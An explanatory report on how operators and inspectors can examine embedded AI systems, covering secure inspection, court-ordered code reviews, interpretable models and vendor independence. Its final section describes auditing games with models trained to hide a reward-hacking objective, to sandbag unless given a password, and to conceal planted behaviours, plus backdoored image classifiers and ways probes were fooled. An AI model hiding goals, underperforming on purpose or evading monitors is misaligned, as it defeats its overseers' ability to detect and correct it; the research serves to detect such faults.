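The first is remote access, where the weights stay on the vendor's servers. The inspector sends requests, such as "calculate the gradients for these readings", and receives the results. The inspector could also develop tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to run on the real one. The interface needs careful design because some results reveal the weights. If the interface returned each weight multiplied by its input, an inspector who entered a vibration reading of 4 and got back 2 would know that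 the weight was 0.5.

Remote tools of this kind are still immature. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined's PySyft software has supported evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which protected hardware shielded both the model and the tests. These evaluations covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

The second safeguard is secure premises at the vendor's site, where inspectors use the vendor's machines with whatever access they need. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit facilities in person. Inspectors can work more flexibly on site than through a remote interface, but the visits cost more. Brundage and colleagues add that the vendor should not be able to watch or influence the tests, because it could then prepare its models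 for them.

The third safeguard is legal. Financial auditors already see confidential records under non-disclosure terms, professional standards and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules for AI auditors could reduce the risk of a leak to roughly that posed by the vendor's own staff. Employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

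Giving outsiders access still carries some risk. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the main benefit of giving them no access before a model's release is minimising security risks and demands on capacity.

The cost looks more manageable when operators share it. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. If the 731 hospitals using Epic's second sepsis model split a $1 million inspection equally, each would pay about $1,370. Epic's model is far smaller than the systems these estimates cover, so inspecting it should be cheaper.

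Operators would have to trust the inspector as well as the vendor. An inspector paid by the vendor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between vendor and inspector and, at the higher levels, payment from another source. The inspector might also not examine what the operator needs to know. A report that the monitor works well on air-cooled generators is of little use to a plant with hydrogen-cooled ones, so operators would need a way to submit their own readings and concerns. The findings should lapse when the vendor changes the model or the software around it.

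### One incident and three investigators

Inspecting an AI system before it fails requires different evidence from investigating it afterwards. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's imagined case, the financial advice firm's AI assistant recommends a fraudulent product for weeks, then makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone might have poisoned the training data, planted a false document among those the assistant retrieves, or hidden an instruction in its input. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also have caused the failure.

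When the firm replays the suspicious document alone, the behaviour does not recur. The firm's logs show that the transaction checks ran as configured. It can therefore say with medium confidence what happened on its side, but it can't look inside the model.

The model's provider has the weights and the data from the last stage of training. It uses training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example influenced an output, and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate this finding as high confidence, but they caution that such methods are often approximate for large models and should be treated as indicators, not automatic proof.

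An outside regulator builds a substitute model from the assistant's outputs and shows that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but can't tell whether the model or its inputs caused it. The regulator then learns that the provider has already updated the model, so it can't be sure it examined the right version. It therefore has low confidence in its conclusion.

The case is invented, and nobody has yet tested the framework on a body of real investigations, so the confidence ratings are only illustrative. But the problem the case describes is plausible. The provider holds the most revealing evidence and may also be at fault, and the firm that first notices the harm depends on the provider's cooperation.

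Weights and training data last for years but usually stay with the provider. Activations may disappear within a single request, so the decision to record them has to be made beforehand. For a small model, recording them takes little storage. If the generator monitor saved the eight values in its middle layer with every score, a year of them would take up about 7 megabytes. The plant couldn't interpret the values, but an inspector with the right probe could use them to investigate a missed fault.

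### Inspections ordered by courts

Twenty people charged with drink-driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breathalyser made by Draeger. Draeger at first refused to make the source code available, so the retired judge appointed to assess the device had to rely on experts' black-box tests, which checked its readings against samples of known alcohol concentration. He found it reliable. Experts then examined the code.

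Hoens (2008), writing for the state's Supreme Court in *State v. Jane H. Chun*, acknowledged the force of the argument that how a device works matters little if it keeps giving the right answer. But after Draeger joined the case in 2007, the court sent it back so that two independent testing organisations could examine the code.

The program they examined normally took two breath samples and measured each in two ways, giving four readings. If the readings were too far apart, the device asked for a third sample, making six. The programmer had set aside memory for only four, so the device lost one particular reading. If that was the lowest valid one, the device reported the next lowest as the driver's result. For example, if the lost reading was 0.079 and the next was 0.081, the device, which drops the third decimal, would report 0.08, the legal limit for most drivers, instead of 0.07.

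Draeger's own expert identified the flaw, and the programmer admitted responsibility for it. Judging from the court's opinion, about 5% of people tested would ordinarily need a third sample. Samples of known concentration presumably gave consistent readings and so seldom required one. The third sample is therefore a real counterpart of the maintenance tag, since the tests were unlikely to cover it. In both cases, someone who knew about the condition could have tested it without seeing the code.

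After the inspection, the court still held the Alcotest generally reliable. A defence expert had alleged thousands of programming errors, but the court found that only one of the four main issues, the memory error, could produce a wrong report. The printed reports had listed all six readings correctly, so the state could recalculate old results without retesting anyone. The court also ordered future printouts to show the software version, a simple step towards version attestation.

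In a later case, *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, considered the terms on which the defence could inspect TrueAllele, a program that had linked a murder defendant to DNA on a gun and a ski mask. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let a defence expert view the source code under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The expert replied that he could not inspect the code rigorously without running it. The company's founder estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years.

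The court ordered access to the code and development records under a protective order, citing problems with two similar programs. A 2017 review had found that New York City's DNA software was unreliable and did not work as intended, and analysts had found errors in a competitor, STRmix, in 2015. Cybergenetics had cited more than 30 validation studies and publications, but according to Upturn, a group that campaigns on technology and justice, the version used in the case was newer than all the validation studies.

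People wrote the code in these cases, and the Alcotest's programmer could explain under oath how the error got there. No one could explain a weight in a neural network that way. The cases are good evidence that confidential inspection is workable and can find faults that earlier testing missed, but they don't show that it would work as well on a trained model. Showing that would take experiments that compare inspectors with different kinds of access.

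Courts do not always grant access to code. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered an insurer to hand over documents about how its nH Predict tool works and why the company developed it. Patients allege that the insurer used the tool in place of doctors to deny care. The insurer did not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, because the court was not persuaded they were relevant to a breach-of-contract claim. In January 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Texas ruled that OpenAI need not produce source code in a lawsuit over the integration of ChatGPT into Apple products, according to Mealey's *Federal Magistrate Judge Denies Musk X Entities Access To OpenAI Source Code* (2026).

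The Minnesota ruling depended on what the patients had to prove, and the New Jersey defendants had their liberty at stake. A power company in a contract dispute over a missed fault might get the vendor's design documents but not access to the model. The company would be safer negotiating a right to inspect the model before buying the monitor.

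## The case for models that can be read or replaced

An inspector with the weights, a test copy and trained staff may still be unable to say why the generator monitor's network produced a score of 82. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough not to need such an inspector. Government advice on buying industrial equipment suggests a different remedy, which is to keep the ability to change vendors. A plant that can install another company's model can replace the first one even if nobody ever explains it.

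### Why an explanation can be wrong

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes interpretable models, whose calculations a person can follow, from post-hoc explanations of black box models. A post-hoc explanation is usually a second model that imitates the original. The imitation can't be perfect, because if it matched the original in every case, people could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

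An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model that fits the effect of age badly can attribute some of that effect to race, because the two are correlated in the data. An explanation of the generator monitor could similarly attribute its output to bearing temperature when the network had reacted to the load.

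*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) offers a reply to Rudin. It turns explanations into predictors and measures how much accuracy they lose. The loss was small on its datasets, which supports keeping an accurate opaque model and explaining it. But its predictors add up a separate contribution from each input, so the test can't show whether an explanation conveys that two readings matter only in combination, such as a warm bearing at low load. The researchers also found during development that the obvious way of reading the output of LIME, a popular explanation method, reversed every explanation, so an engineer who missed the error would have concluded that a hotter bearing lowers the risk.

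### A scoring table for the generator

One kind of readable model is a scoring table. This one is invented:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Bearing vibration above 7 mm/s | 3 |
| Vibration up by a quarter or more in seven days | 2 |
| Bearing more than 10 °C above normal for the load | 2 |
| More than a year since the last inspection | 1 |
| Cold start within the past hour | −2 |
| Maintenance tag on | −6 |

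A second table converts the total into a risk:

| Total points | 0 or less | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure within 30 days | under 1% | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

If the first three conditions apply to generator 2, it scores 7 points and the risk is 88%. The crew can see which readings are responsible. They can also work out that the risk would drop to 5% without the vibration sensor's 5 points, so they should first check the vibration with a hand-held meter in case the sensor is faulty. They could do neither with the one-page record for generator 2. The table also suggests that the model would miss a short circuit in the rotor unless it also caused heat or vibration, because no row uses an electrical measurement.

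The last row shows the effect of the forgotten maintenance tag. With the tag on, the same generator scores 1 point and the risk appears to be 2%. An engineer who saw this could ask the vendor to make the tag expire at the end of a shift.

A readable model also makes it easier for people to add information missing from its data. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, an engineer who hears a bearing grinding can see that the model doesn't include noise and treat the sound as extra evidence.

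An algorithm can choose the rows and points from data. One approach is to look for the table that makes this total smallest:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rows

The number λ is the penalty for each row in the table. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a row only if the row cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the points must be whole numbers. With ten possible conditions and points from −10 to 10, there are about 17 trillion possible tables.

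Hospitals have used hand-made risk scores for decades, and researchers now generate such scores this way. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) presents one that uses 15 variables to predict deaths in intensive care. Patients get no points for age up to 45 and 13 points if they are over 80, and a total of 67 means a 50% risk of dying in hospital. A seven-item table in *Risk Factors and Prediction Models for Early and Long-Term Mortality* estimates the risk of death within 90 days of receiving a heart pump, with results ranging from 3.6% to 75%.

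### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She says there is often no significant difference in accuracy when the data are structured and each column means something, like a patient's age or a bearing's temperature. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped much more than the choice of algorithm, because it revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about them.

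She explains this with the "Rashomon set", the set of all models that fit the data about equally well. Because data are finite, this set may be large and varied, in which case it probably includes a readable model. She presents this as a theory, not a proof.

Most of the comparisons below use AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

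Zhu and colleagues tested their 15-variable table on patients from hospitals that had not supplied its training data. The table scored 0.859, compared with 0.871 for APACHE IV, an established score that needs 142 variables. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were the most accurate models in tests on the original data, but they had about a million parameters, compared with at most 82 in the team's tables.

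The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a more flexible readable model. It replaces points with curves:

score = constant + curve for vibration + curve for temperature + … + terms for a few pairs of inputs

A person can plot each curve in an explainable boosting machine (EBM) and see how much it adds to a score. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared how well an EBM and nine other models could tell from 442,067 people's answers to a US health survey who had had a heart attack. The EBM reached 0.8430 and the best opaque model 0.8440. Removing two facts that people usually learn only after heart disease is suspected lowered every model's result by about 0.05, roughly 50 times the gap between the EBM and the best opaque model. A hospital buying such a tool would therefore learn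 more from its list of inputs than from the type of model.

Other results on tables of data are more mixed. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM averaged 0.9188 across 40 datasets, just ahead of two opaque tree ensembles at 0.9174 and 0.9168. But its lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the other 24, the averages imply that one of the tree ensembles was slightly ahead. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the opaque model scored 0.917 and the readable one 0.900. Simple models sometimes do better than opaque ones. In *Comprehensive Benchmarking of Machine Learning Methods for Risk Prediction Modelling* (2025), which used UK Biobank health data, linear models ranked high and the tree ensemble XGBoost did worse in every combination of outcome and inputs.

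The newest opaque models are harder to match. *TabAbax* (2026) reports results for 99 methods on the 51 datasets of TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data. The best EBM's average rank was 55. TabArena also measures a method's "improvability", which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than that method's, averaged over all datasets. The EBM's improvability was 20.6%, compared with 16.7% for CatBoost, a widely used tree ensemble, and 3.3% for LimiX-2, a recent model pretrained on many tables. Cutting the error by a fifth could mean raising an AUROC from 0.90 to 0.92. Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against the opaque models of 2018, but less well against those of 2026.

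These newer models can be slow. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' test, the strongest one took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second. A small industrial controller might run the EBM but probably not the slower model.

### Raw signals from sensors

Opaque models do best on raw signals, where a single value means little. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) reports that deep learning dominates benchmarks for data recorded over time, but argues that networks built around experts' concepts could be interpretable without losing accuracy. Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring*, studied wearable devices that record movement, skin temperature, heart rate and sweating. They warn that models that rely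 on interpretable features often perform worse, partly because such features miss some of how a signal changes over time. They therefore keep the opaque network and explain it afterwards. Their method splits the signal into parts that a specialist would recognise, removes as many as it can without changing the network's output much, and presents the remaining parts as the explanation.

Results for machinery need more caution. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) found that most studies of bearing faults used recordings from the same bearing in both the training and test data. A model can then recognise the bearing instead of the fault. Earlier studies it cites found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 40–60% when the test bearings were new to the model. In the paper's own stricter tests on four datasets, deep networks did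 better on some and simpler methods on others, though not all the simpler methods produce readable models.

Either a scoring table or a network could suit the generator monitor, depending on its input. If it takes one temperature and one vibration level per sensor every five minutes, a scoring table may do well. If it takes the raw vibration waveform, a network has more information to use. A vendor could also calculate a few meaningful quantities from the waveform, such as the vibration at the frequency a damaged bearing produces, and put those in the table.

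### Readable line by line

A model can consist of readable parts and still be hard to follow. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines models made of many short rules. Several rules can apply to one case, sometimes supporting opposite conclusions, so no single rule gives the model's conclusion. The EBM has a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues found that theirs had about a thousand splits, as many as some opaque tree ensembles. The more compact readable models in the 40-dataset comparison trailed the best by 0.6 to 1.4 points on a 100-point AUROC scale. Much of the evidence that readable models match opaque ones therefore comes from models less readable than the generator's six-row table.

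A readable model can also learn something an expert would reject, but the expert can at least see the problem. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) points out that an EBM's explanations, though transparent, may not make sense to someone who knows the field. Zhu and colleagues let users require that predicted risk never falls as a particular measurement gets worse, and this made their models more accurate at other hospitals.

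People can also edit a readable model directly. Bin Tareaf and colleagues' EBM detected 75% of women's heart attacks and 89% of men's. Deleting its terms for sex left a gap of about 4 percentage points, because other inputs carried some of the same information. Weakening those terms and adjusting the starting score for each sex reduced the gap to about 1 point. But using a different threshold for each sex worked equally well, including on an opaque model.

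### Who would have to build one

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the opaque model, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely be used for these decisions. With embedded AI, the vendor would have to bear that burden, because a hospital or power plant usually lacks the data to build an interpretable model.

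It would be hard to tell whether two models perform equally well. The vendor's model in the one-page record caught 18 of 20 generator failures. If a scoring table caught 17 of the same 20, the difference would be one generator.

Rudin's weaker proposal would make companies report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A power plant could require this in a contract, but it should also ask which methods the vendor tried. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), two readable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, scored 0.358 and 0.932 out of 1, while the opaque XGBoost scored 0.974. A vendor that reported only the logistic regression would make readable models look much worse than they are.

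The main objection to a strict rule is that patients need good results more than they need readable models. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, prefer interpretable models "whenever performance requirements allow". They compare a hypothetical unexplained diagnostic tool that has a 2% error rate with a doctor who can explain every decision but has a 15% error rate, and expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool. Choosing the doctor would mean 130 more errors among 1,000 patients. Rudin's rule would allow the tool in that case, because the rule applies only when a readable model performs as well.

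Vendors also have financial reasons not to build readable models. These models take more computing and expert time to build, and Rudin admits that companies could lose their profits if customers could copy them. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. Operators need vendors to disclose their models as well as make them simple, because a vendor could build a readable model and keep it secret, as Epic did with its first sepsis model.

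### Images, sound and language

A scoring table is of little use for photographs, because no single pixel means anything. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with examples it learned in training. To identify a sparrow, it matches the head, throat and feathers to stored examples and adds up the similarities. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. They are only partly readable, because a person can see that the network matched two heads but not why it scored them as similar.

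Readable models are even harder to build for language tasks. When an AI office assistant summarises a job application, there is no short list of inputs to which anyone could assign points. A company could use readable rules for a narrow step, such as checking that the summary mentions every qualification in the file, but the model that writes the summary would remain opaque. For products like this, it may be more realistic to let operators change the model than to let them read it.

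### The power to leave

In January 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, with other agencies, published *Secure by Demand*, a guide to buying operational technology. Two of its 12 criteria concern independence from the vendor. Under "ownership", operators should have full autonomy over a product, including maintenance and changes. Under "open standards", a product should work with other companies' products so that buyers can switch and aren't trapped if a manufacturer goes out of business.

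The guide is about industrial products in general, but its questions suit an embedded model. A plant could ask:

- whether a local engineering firm may maintain the model
- whether testing the model would void the warranty
- whether the vendor stores the plant's readings where the plant can't get at them.

The last question may matter most, because a replacement model needs past readings and failure records. The agencies object to dependence on vendors only when it is unintended or unnecessary, or when nobody knows who is responsible for what.

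To run another model inside the same product, a plant must be able to get readings out of the monitor and send scores back in. A standard such as OPC UA, which lets equipment from different makers exchange data, can carry the readings out. The vendor must allow the scores in and specify their scale, how often they must arrive and what the panel does if none arrives. Without that interface, the plant can still run a second model on its own computer and show the score on a separate screen. For the scoring table, that computer would need little more than a spreadsheet.

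In an escrow arrangement, the vendor deposits the model with an independent company, which releases it to customers if the vendor goes bankrupt or ends support. The weights alone would be of little use, so the deposit should also include the software that prepares the readings, the thresholds, instructions for rebuilding the system and the right to use any part that came from another company. The independent company could test the deposit by rebuilding the monitor and checking that it gives the same scores as the original on 100 recorded cases. The vendor would have to renew the deposit after every update. Escrow doesn't help a plant that is only dissatisfied with the model, because a vendor that still supports the model has no duty to release it.

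### Running an open-weight model

An organisation can also download a model whose developer has published the weights and run it on its own computers. In late 2026 the best open-weight language models were some months behind the best closed ones. That lag may not matter much for summarising documents. Size can matter more, because one high-end processor can hold a model with 30 billion weights, but the largest models need several servers.

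An operator that holds the weights decides when the model changes. It can keep the version it tested, record activations and invite an inspector without asking a vendor. But the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and they often come without the training data. If the assistant leaves a qualification out of a summary, the operator can rerun the request repeatedly and still not know why. Holding the weights also doesn't help if the office software doesn't support outside models.

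### The cost of replacing a model

Switching models takes a lot of work even when the product allows it. A score of 70 from the new model may not mean the same as a 70 from the old one, so the plant must set new thresholds and retrain staff. It also has to test whether the new model is better. If the plant has ten generators and each fails once in 100 months on average, it will see about 1.2 failures a year and need nearly 17 years to test the model on 20 of them. Replaying old recordings helps only if the plant kept them, and a small operator has so few failures that it would have to rely on data pooled from many sites. A certified product may also need new approval.

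The operator also takes over the vendor's work of watching for drift, fixing faults and telling staff about bad advice. If the new model misses a failing bearing, the vendor can say its own model would have caught it, and the warranty may no longer apply. For a high-risk system, the operator may also inherit the provider's duties under the EU's AI Act.

The plant already answers for what happens to its generators, but if it replaced the model, it would no longer share that responsibility with the original vendor. A large utility with its own data scientists might accept that, but a small waterworks would probably do better to pay a second vendor to supply the replacement, test it and answer for it under contract.

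## Whether access to internals finds faults that testing misses

The forgotten maintenance tag was an invented fault in a one-line formula. It shows how weights could reveal a problem that tests had missed, but not how often this happens with real networks. To find out, researchers run auditing games. One team trains a model with a secret fault, and a second team, given some level of access to the model, tries to find it. Because the first team knows the fault, it can score the second team's report, which nobody can do for a product whose faults are unknown.

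### Training data or internals

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game involving a chatbot with a bad motive, and several later games built on it. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human judge. The researchers invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. The researchers then trained it never to reveal this aim.

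After a period of open investigation, each of four teams learned one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. The three teams that had the model and a sample of its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, failed.

Four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. That team also lacked both the internals and the training data, so the result alone can't show which mattered.

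Anthropic found that the training data had been crucial. A very small part of it described the reward model's errors, so a team that found those documents could read a list of them. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, which sorts a network's activations into features that a person can try to label. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active features and the training texts that activated them.

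When the researchers typed the same sentence into an ordinary search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, it found the same documents without using the model. Finding them therefore didn't show that the researchers had uncovered information hidden in the model.

The sparse autoencoder did better when the investigator started from a symptom. When the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe, for example, searching the training data for that recipe turned up more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward model errors, a topic that shares no words with the recipe. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

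The generator monitor's training records could be just as revealing. If every reading taken with the maintenance tag on came from a healthy machine, an engineer who noticed this would have a good idea of the fault without seeing the model's weights.

In a later test on the same model, access to internals helped auditors even without the training data, but they still failed most of the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool made from two extra copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a sentence, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the sentence alone. Training rewards sentences that allow a good reconstruction. Auditors who had this tool but not the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

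The tool's explanations can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that they sometimes mention details that were never in the text, and recommends checking the tool's findings by other methods. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested versions of the tool on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. One version that started from implausible statements rebuilt the activations nearly as well as normal versions did, although 99.3% of what it wrote was implausible. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true.

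### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder game, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means performing below true ability in a test. The red team prepared five language models, two of which gave poor answers unless the input contained a password. It trained both to imitate a real, weaker model so that their mistakes would look natural. Some of the models, including honest ones, also had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

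A blue team of three or four people had to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second it had 80 more and could also retrain the models. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
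|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a disguised copy of a small public model | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one model out of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The rules rewarded extreme percentages, so the team's figures probably overstate its confidence, but the direction of the errors is clear.

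The most instructive mistake concerned the model Yew. The red team made Yew by adding layers that did nothing to the same small model the blue team was using as a trusted reference, which made it look larger. The blue team expected better performance from a model of that size and took its ordinary failures to be deliberate.

### Why the probes misfired

In the first phase, the blue team used probes, simple classifiers that detect a particular kind of information in a model's activations, to recognise deception. For the training examples, it told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and followed this with a true or false statement. The team hoped that whatever distinguished the two sets of examples would also appear when a model gave a wrong answer on purpose. The probes were right about Cedar, whose scores were high across many tasks and well above those of the reference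 model.

But the probes also reacted to double negatives and repeated multiple-choice options. The red team had seen earlier deception probes do this, so it trained Baobab and Oak to produce both. The blue team could see which words set off the probes but had no clean way to subtract those words' effect.

Maple's scores were too high for a different reason. The team compared each model's scores with that model's scores on a small set of ordinary conversations. When they later used a larger and more varied set, Maple no longer stood out. An engineer would make the same mistake by judging a generator's vibration in January against a baseline recorded only in July.

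One of Oak's probes did not track deception. Its score did not rise when the team told Oak to underperform, so the team rightly ignored it. The team had no equally convincing way to show that Cedar's probe worked, and in the end it gave more weight to transcripts and prompts.

### What retraining added

In the second phase, the team trained most of the models on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much they improved, because a model that already has an ability should recover it quickly. Cedar improved sharply on several tasks, which revealed that it had been hiding abilities, and the same method helped to clear Maple. The team ran out of time before trying it on Yew or on Oak's hacking exercises. The researchers later found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

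Retraining sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. The honest model Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team kept suspecting it of sandbagging. Retraining was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving it existed.

Inspecting a model's internals also takes more access than most operators could realistically expect. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* acknowledges that the promising detection methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

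The game included only ten models, counting those in a practice round, and one blue team. In the practice round, the red team made only a token effort to hide the sandbagging. With only black-box methods, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three that were not sandbagging. Much of its later failure may be due to the red team trying harder to hide the sandbagging, and an operator looking for an honest mistake would not face such an opponent.

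### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Games with human teams are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the humans with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to a country, in versions of one language model. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess in two ways, which produced 56 models.

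The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The last column below gives a likely answer for an office assistant such as Copilot.

| What the agent had | How it worked | Success rate | Could a customer of a finished product do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Sending messages and setting the model's standing instructions | 35.5% | Messages yes, standing instructions usually not |
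| Chat plus assisted text completion | Giving the model raw text, without the chat format, and letting it continue | 58.0% | Rarely |
| Chat plus assisted user sampling | Making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply | 53.2% | Rarely |
| Chat plus assisted prefilling | Writing the first words of the model's answer for it | 51.6% | Rarely |
| Chat plus honesty steering | Altering activations to push the model towards honesty | 22.3% | No |

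In the assisted versions, a second model wrote many varied prompts and collected the results. Without that help, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The best tools are black-box in that they don't use the model's weights or activations, but they need control over the exact text that reaches the model. The customer of an office assistant can't remove the fixed format and hidden instructions around each request, or write the opening words of the model's answer. Even the 35.5% may be too high for such a customer, because the agent could write the standing instructions itself. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could use every tool in the table.

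White-box tools, which use a model's internals, helped mainly with the easier models. The easiest had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On these, the agent succeeded 40.2% of the time with chat alone, 46.9% on average with white-box tools, and 86.6% with assisted text completion. White-box tools made hardly any difference on models that had the same training against confession but had learned from example conversations. On models with the stronger training, the agent's success rate was three or four percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

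There were exceptions, such as a model that quietly resisted AI regulation. Chat revealed this in only one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found it in eight, because several of the active features were about regulation, so the agent could ask about it next. But assisted prefilling revealed it in 15. Another model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this, but assisted user sampling revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model kept generating users who said they worked at Anthropic.

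### Evidence that the investigator does not use

Some tools produced good evidence but didn't improve the results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often neglected a useful tool, and in two thirds of the runs where they had plain text completion, they never tried it. They also followed false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those. Finally, agents failed to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated at programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming competitions, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

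People have the same difficulty. The UK team set aside a probe that pointed to Cedar. At the power station, a sparse autoencoder might list "cold start", "low load" and "maintenance" among the active features, and an engineer might see nothing odd about "maintenance" if the machine had just been serviced. Access to internals is therefore less useful to an operator with nobody who knows how to use the results. A stronger AI investigator could partly make up for that lack of expertise, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

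AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because all 56 of its models had something to find. The UK game included three honest models in its final round, and the investigators misjudged all three in the first phase.

### Twin image classifiers

Image classifiers are closer to many embedded products, since they take in numbers and return a label without conversation. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), investigators received pairs of small networks that sort photographs into ten categories. One network in each pair was normal, and the other had learned to label pictures with a small red triangle in the corner as trucks, which it did about 90% of the time. On ordinary photographs, the accuracy of the two differed by 0.4% on average, so a standard test would not have told them apart.

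The most successful method used gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. For each picture, the investigators calculated:

altered picture = original picture + η × direction

They changed each value in the picture by an amount set by η, in whichever direction made the network more likely to give a chosen wrong label. They did this for many pictures and labels, and guessed that the network that was easier to push into giving the wrong label was the faulty one.

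This method was right for 82% of 50 pairs, where guessing would average 50%. A method that used only the outputs, by adding random noise to the pictures and measuring the drop in accuracy, was right 58% of the time. But access to the internals did not guarantee success. One method that altered activations was right 43% of the time, and another that compared the two networks' features was right for 9 of 15 pairs, which guessing could easily match.

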